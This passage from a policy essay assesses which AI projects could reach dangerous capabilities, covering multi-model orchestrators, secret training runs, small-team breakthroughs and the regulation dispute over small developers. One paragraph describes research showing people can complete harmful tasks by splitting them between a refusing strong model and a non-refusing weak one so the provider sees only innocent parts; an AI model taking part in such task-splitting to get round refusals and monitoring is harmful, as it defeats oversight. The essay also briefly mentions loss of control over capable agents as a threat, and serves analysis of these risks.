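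The claim that Fugu Ultra matches Fable holds for some benchmarks but hasn't held up well in early use. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026), the researcher Ethan Mollick found it extremely slow and not as good as Fable in practice. His usual coding tests took 30 minutes. Other users thought it was good at reviewing code.

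The Decoder also points out that the system depends on the models in its pool. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut Sakana off in June, Fugu would have lost most of its ability. Sakana now claims to have solved this problem. Its *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* describes version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra as using "open and specialized models" without relying on any one company's closed model. It reports the best or joint best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is Sakana's own. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra aren't in the pool, but Sakana doesn't rule out other closed models. If all the models in the pool are open, nobody can switch the system off by withdrawing one.

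A more worrying product is Fugu Cyber. Sakana says it is comparable to Mythos Preview and scores 86.9% on CyberGym, a test based on known software flaws. But doing well with known flaws is much easier than carrying out a long attack like the one Mythos Preview finished for AISI, and Sakana's comparison doesn't include such an attack. An independent test on AISI's ranges would show whether Fugu Cyber can carry one out.

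Assembled systems could also weaken the leading companies' safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people could complete more harmful tasks by pairing a strong model that refuses dangerous requests with a weak one that doesn't than by using either alone. The strong model does the difficult parts that look innocent, and the company that runs it sees only those parts, so it may not notice anything wrong.

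Many groups could build such a system. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper from the company Persis Capital, describes another coordinator for existing models, which always uses more computation than a single request. An assessor should test the whole system, since testing the models separately could miss what they can do together. Companies can also look for customers who send huge numbers of requests that make sense only as parts of a larger task.

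### Secret projects

A government or company might train a frontier model in secret. No secret project of that size is publicly known, but we would expect that whether or not one exists. A large training run does leave traces, though, and power use is the hardest to hide.

The table estimates how many H100 chips it would take to finish various training runs in 100 days, and how much electricity they would use. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

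| Training run | FLOP | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general model | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| At the threshold in California's law | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| At the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 640 | 0.9 megawatts |

Four hundred megawatts is the average power use of about 330,000 American homes. A site that size needs its own substations and large cooling systems, which satellites can photograph. Newer chips would need somewhat less power, and a government could spread the work over several sites or put it next to a big factory. A four-megawatt run would fit in an ordinary data centre.

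Power use also can't show what the chips are doing, so a company could secretly train a model in a publicly known data centre. Anthropic had three trained but unreleased models when METR published its November study, so the most likely place for a hidden frontier model is inside a leading company. Satellites can't detect such a model, and outsiders depend on evaluators with access or on what staff tell them. For example, an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

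Chip sales are a second source of evidence. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an unexplained order for 100,000 of them would stand out. But smuggling makes the records incomplete. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In one place, 140,000 H100s could have done a training run of almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of Grok-3's. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, but the wide range of the estimate shows how much hardware outsiders can lose track of.

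Hiring can reveal a project that power and chip records miss. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that they were working on a bomb. An assessor could similarly look for well-known AI researchers who change jobs and then stop publishing. This works better for finding a project than for judging its progress. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, stated its aim publicly, and outsiders knew who worked there. But by spring 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product, so outsiders had no model to test.

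A project that needs 400 megawatts of power is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it, though its progress may stay hidden. Power use is almost no help in finding projects that need less than about ten megawatts.

### A small team with a new method

All these estimates assume that danger comes from something like today's large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that it will come from a different kind of AI, which a small team could build with very little compute.

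Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers without anyone redesigning their brains for each task, so they must have some general method of learning. Byrnes thinks most of this method is a fairly simple procedure that runs throughout the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A brain also does far less computation in a lifetime than a data centre in a training run. By one rough estimate, it does about 3 × 10²³ operations by adulthood, which would cost around $200,000 on rented chips. Byrnes goes further and guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough, even for training.

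Byrnes also expects little warning. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, so they became useful long before they were very capable. A system that learned without imitation would seem unimpressive until its method mostly worked. Byrnes has guessed that going from the first useful version to superintelligence might then take dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. Twenty people would need five years to do 100 person-years of research, but 400 people could do it in three months if they could divide up the work. Because the system would improve so fast, he doubts that its developers would release early versions, and he is pessimistic about regulation.

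The brain shows that such a method exists, but not that anyone is about to find it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without discovering how to build one. If a small team did get promising results, larger companies would probably notice and develop the idea faster, because they have more staff and chips. Those companies' AI might also find the method first. One of the essay's critics gave about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI.

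The history of AI supports both sides to some extent, since new ideas have often come from small groups but the dangerous abilities have so far come from large ones. Eight researchers, including Sakana's co-founder Llion Jones, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Training their larger model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a small team made the decisive discovery with a few chips. But that model could do little besides translate sentences. Today's leading models took about 40 million times as much compute to train, which only a few companies could pay for.

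That record is good evidence about transformers but weaker evidence about a method that works differently. It still seems unlikely that a small team will reach superintelligence first, especially now that language models are improving so quickly, but an assessment based on compute and benchmark scores would give no warning if one did. A warning sign would be a system that learns a difficult skill from scratch, with little data and few chips, and then learns an unrelated one in the same way. Such a result might appear in an obscure paper about a toy problem, or its discoverers might not publish it.

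### The dispute over small developers

If small developers can build dangerous models, a law that covers only large companies will miss them, but a law that covers every developer may burden thousands of harmless firms. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks lawmakers are about to make the second mistake.

In September, David Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" and said they could slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He saw no need for evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. In October, he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and Sacks expected it to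 cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. By the end of November, he was pointing out that this threshold was about 100 times below the leading models.

Sacks's economic argument is that complying costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $10 million. He adds that a large company usually has one family of models to assess, while many businesses now use small models made for particular jobs.

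In the article reprinted by Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply that small models carry their own risks. People can download and customise some of these models, which may then have few safeguards.

Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is a poor definition of the frontier in late 2026, since dozens of models have probably passed it. But his claim of a duopoly is hard to reconcile with his June estimate that the US leads China by six to nine months, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If that estimate is right, Chinese projects will reach today's frontier within a year, and a law that ignores them or their downloadable models will soon be out of date.

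The advocates are right about the risk, but a lower compute threshold is a bad way to deal with it. Even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss Evo 2, and one low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary language models. Lawmakers could instead set a separate threshold for biological models, as the 2023 order did, and require tests before anyone releases the weights of a highly capable model. Most small firms would not have to do anything under these rules.

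The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, deals with the cost by setting duties according to a developer's size. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and have annual audits. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. This would spare start-ups the heaviest costs, but it would also spare a small developer of a dangerous biological model.

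Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December. Liability gives a rich company a strong reason to be careful. It is a much weaker deterrent for a start-up that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, and it does not deter someone who modifies a model anonymously.

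### The threats for which only a few projects matter

The claim that only a few projects are close is strongest for automated AI research and for loss of control over the most capable agents. Both seem to require a model at or near the frontier, and running enough copies of it to transform research takes a great many chips. The exceptions would be a large secret project, which would probably leave traces, and a small team of the kind Byrnes describes, which might leave none.

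For cyberattacks, the claim holds only temporarily and only for the newest abilities. Only OpenAI is known to have announced a model at a level like Critical, but within two months of that announcement, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack a browser. For attacks on ordinary company networks, the claim is already false, because anyone with enough hardware can run a model that sometimes succeeds.

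The claim that only two or three projects have dangerous capability is weakest in biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have both crossed their own thresholds for known biological weapons. Open-weight models have since matched the general ability of OpenAI's 2025 models, and nobody has measured how far they lag in biology, so other projects may have this capability too. Many laboratories that appear on no list of frontier developers also build specialised biological models. The number of people with the skill, equipment and materials to use these models limits the danger from them, so controls on laboratories and DNA orders would do more good than an agreement among the leading AI companies.
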